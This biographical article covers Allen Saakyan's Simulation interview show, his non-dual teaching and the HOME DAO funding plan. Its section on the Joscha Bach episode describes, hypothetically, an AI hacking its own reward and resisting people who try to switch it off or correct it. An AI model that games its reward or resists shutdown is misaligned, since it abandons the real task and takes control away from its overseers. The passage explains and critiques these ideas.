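# Allen Saakyan and the Simulation interview show

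## Education and the start of Simulation, as told in early interviews

Allen Saakyan is the founder and host of Simulation, a series of long interviews about science, technology, consciousness and the future of humanity. He publishes them on YouTube and as a podcast, and the numbered episodes eventually passed four hundred. Early sources call the show the Simulation Series. In the Rupert Spira Podcast's *Episode 14* (2020), Spira, a spiritual teacher, talks with Saakyan about consciousness. A short description accompanying the episode calls Simulation a YouTube channel that asks many kinds of thinkers about humanity and the nature of reality. Stewart Alsop, host of the podcast Crazy Wisdom, also introduces Saakyan as the host of the Simulation Series.

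Saakyan's life before the show is harder to establish because most of his published biography is self-description. The early part comes from two podcast interviews, one with Lisa Betts-LaCroix on Super Power U and one with Kevin Siskar on Ambition Today, a podcast about entrepreneurs. Betts-LaCroix was also the guest on episode 37 of Simulation, and Siskar and Saakyan interviewed each other in a single conversation for both podcasts. Podcasters often trade appearances this way, which gives a host little reason to test a guest's story. The interviews are good evidence of how Saakyan wanted to present his work at the time, but weaker evidence of the events themselves.

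### Leaving college

Saakyan told Betts-LaCroix that a passion for entrepreneurship led him to drop out of college after his second year. He moved to Silicon Valley, where he wanted to spend his time learning how people can make the most of their potential. Neither host's summary names the college, the subject or the year. Neither mentions a company that Saakyan started or worked for before Simulation, despite his interest in entrepreneurship.

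Saakyan instead described a programme of self-education. He urged listeners to read as much as possible. He thought a person at a computer has full control over whether to drift through social media or look for a good source of knowledge, though he admitted that he sometimes drifted and had to pull himself back. The names that came up in the conversation give some idea of his reference points: the motivational speaker Tony Robbins; the psychologist Jordan Peterson; the CK-12 Foundation, which provides free school textbooks; and *Powers of Ten*, which steps through the universe from its largest scales to its smallest.

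Siskar's written introduction to Ambition Today's *Allen Saakyan's Simulation, Discussing The Future Of Humanity* starts the story earlier. It presents Saakyan as someone who knew while growing up that he would take a different path, and who wondered why so many people took the same one. That led him to ask how to help others want a path of their own. The introduction doesn't mention college, though leaving it early would fit this account.

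### What the show was for

Saakyan told Betts-LaCroix that he started Simulation out of curiosity and because he liked drawing attention to other people's purpose and contribution. Siskar's introduction instead emphasizes the listener who might be moved to live differently. The motives are compatible, but they would lead an interviewer to act differently, since a host who wants to celebrate a guest's work has less reason to press on its weak points. Betts-LaCroix's summary leans towards celebration, describing the guests as some of the greatest scientists, technologists, entrepreneurs and educators of the time, and Saakyan's job as drawing out their ideas with deep questions.

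Saakyan's method was to ask deep questions, and he recommended doing the same in ordinary life. He wanted people to get past small talk and go further into a subject, through intellect, emotion or both together. He also advised people to show they are listening with their eyes, eyebrows and the rest of their body.

Saakyan may have given a talk during this period at a TEDx event, a locally organised conference licensed by TED. Betts-LaCroix's list of things mentioned in the interview includes "TEDxSanFrancisco – The Art of Powerful Questions", a title that suits Saakyan well. But the entry does not name a speaker, and the list includes plenty of other people's work, so it does not establish that Saakyan gave the talk.

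Saakyan said the theme he kept meeting in the interviews was interconnection among ideas, among people, and between people and technology. He invoked the butterfly effect, in which a small change in one place can have large consequences in another, and said such links would take humanity to its next level and beyond. He also admired polymaths because they connect many subjects. As Betts-LaCroix reports it, this is more a conviction than an argument, since Saakyan does not say which links matter most or why a more connected world should be better and not just more fragile. But it does explain why the show covers so many fields.

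It came with two hopes for civilisation, that people would live on worlds other than Earth and that they would work out how one person can gain something without another having to go without it. Saakyan told Betts-LaCroix that his guests tended to share this wide view, adapt to new ideas and stay open to argument from all sides. Because Saakyan chose the guests, some of that common ground must have reflected his own taste.

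Siskar lists what Saakyan means by "Simulation" among the topics of their conversation but does not explain it in writing. The name may refer to the simulation hypothesis, the proposal that the world we experience is a computer program run by a more advanced civilisation, which would suit a show about the nature of reality. But neither Siskar nor Betts-LaCroix makes that connection in print, and the name could as easily refer to imagining possible futures. The other topics on Siskar's list are why mentorship matters, why people need to talk about the future, how people are trying to improve the world, and what the most beautiful thing in it is.

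### World's Fair

Siskar also introduces Saakyan as the host of World's Fair, a festival of "mind-blowing technology and futuristic talks", and says that he was working to bring back the World's Fair itself. The original world's fairs were huge, months-long international exhibitions where countries and companies showed their inventions. The last full-scale one in the United States was in New Orleans in 1984.

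The festival was almost certainly Worlds Fair Nano, which began in 2016 as a small step towards a new six-month fair in the United States. Its organisers were working outside the international bureau that sanctions official expositions, and in the meantime they held short events in large American cities. The events guide SF Station advertised one in San Francisco as a weekend of "mind-blowing technology, futurist talks", food and interactive art. This is very nearly Siskar's phrase, and the purpose matches too.

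There is good independent evidence that the festival happened. NBC Bay Area's *Take a Peek Into the Future at Worlds Fair Nano San Francisco* announced it for Saturday, March 10, at Pier 48, a date that fell on a Saturday in 2018. Visitors could fly drones, race electric skateboards and eat snacks made with cricket powder, and the advertised topics included artificial intelligence, space exploration and immortality. Keith Sanders collected attendees' impressions in *‘The Day Flew By’*. One attendee remembered a pyramid that combined meditation, biofeedback and rhythmic light as an experiment in expanding consciousness, and stages with talks on living with androids and the future of real news. The festival's mix of engineering and consciousness is close to Simulation's.

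These three accounts confirm that the festival existed, but none mentions Saakyan. The only evidence for his role is Siskar's introduction, where "host" could mean an organiser or the person who introduces speakers on stage. Siskar's remark about reviving the World's Fair suggests a commitment to the project beyond a single weekend, but it does not show that Saakyan was a founder of the festival.

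### When Simulation began

The firmest early date is 11 June 2018, when the Ambition Today episode came out, according to ivy.fm's podcast directory page *Podcast appearances and mentions of kevin siskar*. Siskar was already calling Saakyan the successful founder of Simulation, so the show was running by then. The episode number of Betts-LaCroix's appearance shows that Saakyan had done at least 37 interviews by the time of the Super Power U conversation, but that conversation is undated, so it does not help establish when the show began.

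Betts-LaCroix introduces Simulation as a live show and event series. If Saakyan was holding conversations in front of an audience before publishing them, the show is older than its first published episode. Neither host's summary gives a founding year, so its start can be dated only to June 2018 or earlier.

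## The interviews: formats, guests and the size of the archive

Betts-LaCroix introduced Simulation as a live show and event series, but it settled into long recorded interviews. Saakyan published episode 585, "A Thinking Universe", on 30 December 2019. It lasts an hour and 48 minutes, and the guest was Charles Lindsay, the first artist in residence at the SETI Institute, which searches for intelligent life beyond Earth. According to the episode description (Simulation, 2019), Lindsay went on to direct the residency programme, pairing artists with scientists, and made a book of photographs and word clouds that touches on time travel, near-death experiences and AI. His range suited Saakyan, who likes people who connect many subjects.

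By May 2020 the show had a three-step motto, which Saakyan repeated in descriptions on the podcast feed. Simulation (2020) gives the steps as "Interview Smart People", "Synthesize First Principles" and "Elevate Planetary Consciousness". This is more ambitious than the motives Saakyan gave Betts-LaCroix, because the interviews are meant to supply material for a general theory that would change how people everywhere think. The interviews are easy to document, but the synthesis is harder to find in the episode pages, which list what came up with each guest without comparing guests' views.

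Some episodes also have timestamped show notes that let a listener jump to a topic. The notes for the interview with the AI researcher Joscha Bach have 43 entries. A reader can follow the order of a conversation from such notes, but they reduce several minutes to a phrase and seldom name the speaker.

Saakyan also published shorter pieces, such as a three-minute clip called "Industrialization's Effect on Human Well-Being", which went out on 16 May 2020 with a link to the full interview. In March 2021 the show carried street conversations from Los Angeles, which give a host much less chance to prepare than booked interviews do. The feed credits Ron Vargas with helping to produce and build the show.

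### Hosts interviewing hosts

The joint recording with Kevin Siskar was one of several exchanges with other hosts. Alsop calls the Crazy Wisdom episode with Saakyan a "special dual interview". Alsop presents Crazy Wisdom as a quest for meaning that ranges from AI to spirituality and connects seemingly unrelated subjects, a description that could almost apply to Simulation. Alsop's notes on the episode document the dual format but give no date or topics, so they don't show what Saakyan argued.

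In #584, Tristen Blake interviewed Saakyan on Simulation's own feed. Blake founded the Machine Learning Society and a company building custom social networks for science, technology and culture. The episode is likely to contain more of Saakyan's opinions than most, because Saakyan answers the questions instead of asking them.

Rupert Spira published a conversation with Saakyan on 3 November 2020. According to the Rupert Spira Podcast, the hour-and-a-half conversation is about consciousness and how well the analogy of a dream works for investigating the reality of experience. The analogy is common in non-duality, the spiritual teaching that there is no real separation between a self and the rest of the world. In a dream, the dreamed person and the world around them seem separate, but on waking the sleeper finds that both were the activity of one mind. By analogy, waking life may have the same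 structure, with one consciousness behind all the apparently separate people.

The analogy shows that an experience of separateness can be mistaken, but how much more it shows is debatable. A sleeper discovers the mistake by waking up and comparing the dream with something else, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for waking life. The other people in a dream also have no experiences of their own, as far as anyone knows, whereas those who believe in one shared consciousness usually hold that other people do. Spira's short description doesn't include Saakyan's position on this.

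### Counting the episodes

Betts-LaCroix appeared in #37, Bach in #409 and the spiritual teacher Aaron Abke in #823. Episode #585 is dated 30 December 2019 and #654 is dated 16 May 2020, so the numbering advanced by one every two days on average. The notes for the Bach interview give no date, but if Saakyan numbered episodes in order of release, it came out before the end of 2019.

One long interview every two days is a lot for a small production. Saakyan may have recorded several in a day and released them gradually, so the publication rate is not a reliable measure of preparation time for each guest. Still, few people could read deeply in so many fields at that speed. A host working this way will tend to rely on broad questions that suit any guest, and Saakyan had already made broad, deep questions the core of the method.

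The podcast directory Player FM listed 1,172 items in November 2025, 349 more than the number on the Abke episode (#823). Some of the difference comes from clips, since even a three-minute excerpt counts as one item, and some from Saakyan's solo recordings and the street conversations. There may also be numbered episodes after #823, in which case fewer than 349 of the items are unnumbered.

So 1,172 is not a count of interviews. Even the running episode numbers don't show exactly how many people Saakyan interviewed, because Saakyan was the one answering questions in #584 and some guests came back. For example, the description of #654, with the anthropologist Jason De León, links to an earlier episode with the same guest. The archive has more than eight hundred numbered episodes, provided that Saakyan skipped no numbers, and the number of different guests must be lower.

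### Joscha Bach and "Conscious Machines"

Episode #409 is the best documented of the interviews on AI. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, republished its full notes. *Simulation #409 Dr. Joscha Bach* introduces Bach as vice president of research at the company AI Foundation, who wrote *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, a book about how minds work and how to build machines that perceive, think and learn. Jim Rutt's later podcast interview, *ep 334 worldviews joscha bach*, adds that Bach did research at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, held a senior fellowship at Intel Labs, and then went to the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC).

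Saakyan's conversation with Bach lasts more than an hour and a half. They begin with the state of the world and the idea that society is unstable because nobody has dealt with what the internet did to the order left by the Industrial Revolution. They then discuss how ways of organising a society conflict with systems that aim at endless growth. About a quarter of an hour in, they turn to Bach's path to MIT and the AI Foundation, and then to the relation between minds and the physical world.

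Both host and guest may have contributed to any of these entries, so the notes shouldn't be read as a statement of Saakyan's beliefs. Most of the quoted remarks are presumably Bach's, since he was the guest. The two questions marked in the notes probably came from Saakyan. IAI's speaker profile, *Joscha Bach*, provides separate evidence that the main claim about consciousness is Bach's, quoting him directly: "A physical system cannot be conscious. Only a simulation can be conscious."

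Bach is referring to a model of the world that the brain builds, not to the simulation hypothesis, though out of context the two sound alike. He explains most of the reasoning in the middle of the interview. Nerve cells respond to patterns in their input, and then to patterns among those patterns. Sight, hearing and the other senses build up layers in this way until the brain has a single model of the world. The model also has to include the creature itself, with its aims and point of view, because the creature is part of the situation it must deal with. Everything a person perceives belongs to this model, and the world seems meaningful because the mind has built the person's own purposes into the model.

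A single nerve cell feels nothing, and in the interview the cells come across as fairly interchangeable signal processors. Bach attributes feeling to the self inside the model. In the profile's words, "Consciousness is a simulated property of the simulated self." The notes describe people as characters in a "multimedia novel" that the brain is writing. On Bach's account, the modelled self can be in pain although the tissue that runs the model is not, just as a character in a novel can be afraid although the paper is not.

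Bach claims that only a simulation can be conscious, which allows for simulations that aren't. A weather forecast, for example, models a storm but contains no self that experiences it.

Critics of this kind of view often argue that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so a simulated feeling may be no more a feeling than simulated rain is water. A defender of Bach can reply that wetness is a relation between water and a body, and that a simulated body may stand in the same relation to simulated rain. This reply works well for behaviour but less well for experience, because someone can accept that a system represents itself as being in pain and still ask why there should be any pain. Bach usefully says where consciousness is supposed to be found, but he doesn't settle why a model of this kind should feel like anything.

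If this account is right, a computer could also be conscious if its model were organised in the right way. According to the LessWrong post *agi and consciousness joscha bach*, Bach thinks consciousness is what allows efficient, intelligent agents to form, so understanding it is the key to building machines with general intelligence. Bach returned to the subject in a talk, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*, on whether biological consciousness is a self-organising algorithm that machines could reproduce. In the talk's title, also used for an essay written with Hikari Sorenson, Bach calls the idea a hypothesis, which is more cautious than the "only" in the earlier remark.

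Bach makes the comparison with a novel while discussing dreams, which brings him surprisingly close to the subject of Saakyan's conversation with Spira. Both treat the world of experience as something like a dream. For Bach, the dreamer is a physical brain that produces the dream by computation. In the non-dual version, the dreamer is consciousness itself, and brains are among the things dreamed. The notes include the idea that materialism, which takes matter to be basic, and idealism, which takes mind to be basic, may complement each other. In Bach's view they can, because the brain is material while the world as anyone knows it is mental. A non-dual teacher would probably think this only half right, because it still treats the brain as physical.

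### Motivation, social media and superintelligence

A long stretch of #409 concerns what drives behaviour, since Bach's models do not do so by themselves. According to the interview, a creature has needs, such as food or company, and motivation is how it pushes back against the world to meet them. These needs exist side by side and compete, rather than forming a hierarchy as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's well-known pyramid. Purposes do form a hierarchy, and the interview calls that hierarchy "the shape of your soul". Morals belong with purposes, and should guide people's decisions but not influence their models of how the world is.

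The same reasoning then extends from single minds to groups. According to the notes, people are not very intelligent individually, and what looks like human intelligence is largely the work of generations of specialists talking to one another. Social media could continue that work if each person's posts functioned like thoughts in one shared mind, eventually forming a global brain. One remark reads "Gaia doesn't exist but it would be very useful to have one", using the name for the idea of the Earth as a single living system. Present society instead rewards short games, and the word "tumors" appears next to this point in the notes, a fitting image because a tumour grows at the expense of the body it belongs to.

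Superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human, first comes up as a question about who would be in charge of it. That entry covers nearly six and a half minutes, the longest in the notes. The topic comes up again near the end with what Bach calls the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The theorem is that a superintelligent system will not do anything harder than hacking its own reward function.

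A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. Suppose a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera shows a tidy room. It can tidy the room, or it can cover the camera with a picture of a tidy room. A cleverer robot might find where the points are stored and write in the highest possible number. For a system that can do that, hard tasks are a wasteful way to get points it could give itself.

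"Theorem" is a joke, since there is no proof, and the conclusion depends on the system's goal. If the goal is a high score, the argument is strong. But if the goal is a tidy room and the score is only information about the room, the system has a reason to leave the score alone, much as a parent would refuse a drug that made them falsely believe their sick child had recovered. A system that had hacked its reward could also still be dangerous, because it might go to great lengths to stop people from switching it off or correcting the score, and a good defence could be very hard to build. The theorem is best read as a warning about systems that pursue their own score, and it gives little reason to think a superintelligence would be too lazy to do damage.

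The next question is why an AI much smarter than its makers should serve them. The notes put "should" in capitals, and the word can be read practically or morally. The practical question is what would cause such a machine to serve people. Greater intelligence wouldn't give it a motive to do so, so its builders would have to supply one, and the Lebowski theorem suggests that a clever enough machine could remove it. The moral question is what would justify its makers in expecting it to work for them if a machine can be conscious, as the episode's title suggests. According to the notes, Saakyan and Bach spent little more than a minute on this before changing topic, and no answer is recorded.

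People have the same problem, because they also have something like a reward function and could in principle try to satisfy it directly instead of living the life it was supposed to encourage. Perhaps they mostly don't because human motivation comes "wrapped up in a big ball of stupid", which keeps them from examining it closely enough to change it. If so, a designer who wanted a machine to keep its original purpose might have to hide that purpose from the machine's intelligence, which would become harder as the machine improved.

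## From guest interviews to spiritual teaching and HOME DAO

Saakyan began turning towards spiritual teaching while he was still releasing many guest interviews. The show's slogan changed in late 2019. In the description of episode #580, with an engineer who designs radio astronomy instruments, the show's aim is to "inspire you to build the future". From #581, with a Greek Orthodox priest, the aim is to "uncover the nature of reality and elevate our planet's consciousness". Saakyan kept the second half of the new slogan, slightly reworded, in the three-step motto of 2020.

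The guests changed less abruptly than the slogan. The priest was one of several guests from Sioux Falls, South Dakota, who also included the city's director of innovation, a property investor and the founder of a laser tag centre, so the new slogan about uncovering the nature of reality was also used for an interview about real estate. Seth Kostek had already discussed a "holographic" interpretation of quantum mechanics and non-duality in #579, under the old slogan. Saakyan titled his interview with the psychology professor Jurgen Kremer (#572) "Fallacious Self" and his interview with James Doty of Stanford's neurosurgery department (#586) "No Separation". These titles are close to what Saakyan later taught without a guest, though they don't show what Kremer or Doty argued.

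The format also became looser. Ori Shapira, who co-produced the show, recorded separate conversations with Kremer, Kostek and others under the title "Ori Exploring", and devoted an evening to viewers' questions. These conversations have their own episode numbers, so Saakyan was not the main interviewer in every numbered episode.

The feed lists episodes #569 to #592 under the same date, 30 December 2019, which suggests that Saakyan uploaded them in a batch. Their numbers are therefore a better guide to their order. Episode #567, dated 2 November, still has the old slogan, so the slogan probably changed in the last two months of the year. About ten months later, Saakyan discussed consciousness on the Rupert Spira Podcast.

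### Saakyan as a teacher

The later changes are harder to date because Player FM gives few dates. It lists the newest items first, so the order of the changes has to be inferred from the items' positions and from remarks in their descriptions. One such remark, "First livestream in two years", establishes a gap in livestreams, but Saakyan may have published recorded material in the meantime. If he published nothing during those two years, he returned no earlier than March 2023, because the show was still publishing street conversations in March 2021.

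In this later period, Saakyan published scripted solo videos on non-duality and made a book and a course called "What is I?" with Sky-Ra. Saakyan also appears in the feed under the name "Atlas".

In the scripted solo videos, Saakyan makes the claims himself, so the videos are much better evidence of his views than an interview like the one with Bach. They also have no second person to ask what a word means or raise an objection, and Saakyan had built the show on his skill at asking questions.

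Saakyan says that people suffer because they believe they are separate selves, and that their seeking ends when this belief goes. Non-dual teachers usually reason that a separate self is limited, so there is always something outside it that it lacks or that could harm it. Someone who feels incomplete may expect a promotion to help. It brings relief, but they soon compare themselves with someone more senior and start wanting again. Spiritual experiences can become another thing to want. On this view, no gain can end the seeking, because the seeking comes from the belief in a separate, incomplete self.

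The title "What is I?" resembles "Who am I?", the question that the Indian teacher Ramana Maharshi made famous as a form of self-enquiry. A person who tries it looks for what the word "I" refers to. They find thoughts, moods and bodily sensations, but these come and go, and the person is aware of them, so none seems to be the self that is aware. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume similarly reported that when he looked inward, he always found some perception and never a self that had it.

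Non-dual teachers go further than Hume and conclude that what remains is awareness, without boundaries and the same in everyone. This is the weakest step, because failing to find an edge to one's awareness doesn't show that it has none. The visual field is limited too, though nobody sees its edge as a line with something visible beyond it. Many Buddhists also deny a lasting self but do not conclude that everyone shares one consciousness.

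The claim about suffering could be true even if the claim that all minds are one is false, because a person might still worry less after giving up the idea of a fixed self. But people with depersonalisation, a condition in which they feel detached from themselves, often find it frightening, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim about suffering. A non-dual teacher can reply that these people feel more cut off from life, whereas the teaching is meant to remove that feeling. That is a fair distinction, but it means that losing the ordinary sense of self is not enough to relieve suffering and that much depends on how it is lost. Testimony from teachers can't show how often the practice helps, because people who tried it and got nothing from it seldom go on to teach it.

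In Bach's account, the self is also a model the mind constructs, but a creature needs it to act sensibly. Saakyan's view can accommodate this if a person gives up only the belief in being separate and keeps the practical model, so that they still know, for example, which bills are theirs.

### HOME DAO

HOME DAO, which Saakyan promotes in the feed, is more concerned with practical matters such as rent and electricity bills. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, pools money and makes decisions through rules kept on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers. HOME DAO describes itself as a group that funds public goods, starting with renewable energy, to lower the cost of basic needs. This aim recalls Saakyan's early hope that one person's gain need not be another's loss.

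A project that usually writes its name Home DAO has published a plan with the same purpose and is almost certainly the same group. Its pages on structure, tokens and lending do not name Saakyan and leave his role unclear.

Home DAO's *Why a DAO?* proposes building infrastructure that communities need and using it to back a token, a digital unit that people can buy, hold and trade. Ownership would then be open to people who could never finance a power plant alone, and anyone could inspect the payments on a public ledger. Home DAO also expects income from one set of projects to pay for the next. The ledger makes money easier to follow, but it can't show whether a solar farm exists or how much electricity it produces, so someone still has to visit the site and report honestly.

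Home DAO's *Tokenomics* sets the supply at ten million tokens. Half would go to the treasury, 14% to the core team, 14% to investors, 11% to rewards for holders, 7.5% to a public sale, and the rest to giveaways and advisers. Holders who staked their tokens (locked them into the system) could vote on matters such as which energy projects to fund.

The allocation makes the promise of community control less certain. The core team and investors would own 2.8 million of the five million tokens outside the treasury, or 56%. They would receive their first tokens after a year and the rest in stages over the following two years. After that, if each token carried one vote and the treasury did not vote, the two groups together could outvote all other holders. Home DAO intends to use voting methods that consider people's preferences, which might reduce the power of large holders, but it gives no formula.

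Home DAO would act as general partner, the party that runs an investment fund, and put part of its stake in each project into the treasury. When projects made a profit, it could buy tokens back from the market and "burn" some of them by sending them to an address where nobody can spend them. Each remaining token would then represent a larger share of the whole. But the buyback would use money that could have funded another project, so holders would gain only if Home DAO bought the tokens for less than they were worth.

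Home DAO would eventually like to pay profits directly to people who stake tokens, but it has ruled this out until regulations are clearer and its lawyers approve. This caution is in tension with its statement elsewhere that digital tokens and securities offer all the features and protections of traditional listed securities, because fewer legal questions would remain if that were settled for its own token.

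The lending plan comes closest to explaining how energy would get cheaper. Home DAO's *Refi* (short for regenerative finance) proposes that the group form joint ventures with regulated banks and buy half of their pool of loans to sustainable projects. More lenders would then compete for each project, which would lower interest rates and let developers build more. This makes sense because most of the cost of a solar or wind farm comes before it produces anything, so borrowing costs strongly affect the price of its electricity.

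Households may not benefit, because a developer who borrows more cheaply can keep the savings instead of lowering prices, and token holders also expect a return from the same projects. The conflict would disappear if the customers owned the tokens, since they would receive any profit. But the plan sets aside only a tenth of the supply for the public sale and giveaways, and it doesn't reserve any of those tokens for people who use the electricity.

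Home DAO also plans to lend only about 30% of the money in its treasury, and says this makes it "over-collateralized". Collateral normally means something a borrower pledges and the lender can take if the loan goes bad. The money Home DAO hasn't lent is instead a reserve, and how well it protects the group depends on what the treasury holds. If several loans failed, Home DAO's own tokens would probably lose value because people would want to sell them, while dollars would keep theirs. The group expects fewer than 1% of the loans to default, but it names no bank, borrower or loan that anyone could use to check the figure.

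All of this describes a plan. The undated token page lists the token's address as "TBD" and gives no date for the public sale, so Home DAO had not launched the token when it wrote the page. There is no independent evidence of how many members the group has, how much money it has raised or whether it has built anything.

In *Andrew Bittner*, a profile on Matchmaker.fm, a service that connects podcasters with guests, Bittner describes himself as head of strategic partnerships for Home DAO and chief executive of Guaranteed Clean Energy, which advises schools and municipalities. His work is relevant to the project, and the profile shows that at least one person was presenting Home DAO to the public. But the profile is promotional, gives no figures, and calls Home DAO an "innovative utility company", which is different from a fund that invests in other people's power plants.

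Saakyan's HOME DAO is unrelated to HomeDAO, whose *Year-round residency for web3 founders* advertises five shared houses in Oxford, England, for people starting blockchain companies. The work of HomeDAO's residents is not evidence of what Saakyan's HOME DAO has done.

### Austin and the return of guests

Saakyan later announced a "new chapter" for Simulation, with a move to Austin, Texas, and plans for more guest interviews, livestreams, meditations, music and comedy. The plans were broader than either the original interview show or the solo teaching, and would bring back the live element of the show's early days.

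The guest interviews returned. Saakyan spoke with Emerson Non-Duality in #822 and with Aaron Abke about money and freedom in #823. Both guests come from the spiritual side of Saakyan's interests, though two episodes are too few to establish a new direction. In 2019, by contrast, a few weeks of episodes could include a neuroscientist, a city official and a venture capitalist.

The subject of #823 brings together two ideas of freedom in Saakyan's later work. HOME DAO is based on the idea that people are less free when necessities cost too much. In the non-dual teaching, people are bound by a mistaken belief about who they are, which a rich person can hold as firmly as a poor one. The two ideas are compatible because they address different problems, material hardship and spiritual seeking, and solving one doesn't solve the other. But pursuing both divides a teacher's time, and a listener who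 took the teaching to mean that hardship is only a matter of belief would have little reason to fund a solar farm.

The episode numbers are consistent with a long break. Episode #823 is 169 episodes after #654, which came out in May 2020. At the 2020 rate of one episode every two days, Saakyan would have reached #823 by about April 2021, but #822 and #823 came out only after the announcement about Austin. Either the guest interviews slowed down greatly after May 2020, or Saakyan kept up the pace for another year and then almost stopped.

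The last dated evidence of the show is a Player FM listing from November 2025, though the newest episode in it may be older. There is no evidence of activity in 2026 on the YouTube channel, the podcast, Saakyan's website or HOME DAO. There is also no announcement that Simulation has ended, and Saakyan has returned from a long gap before.
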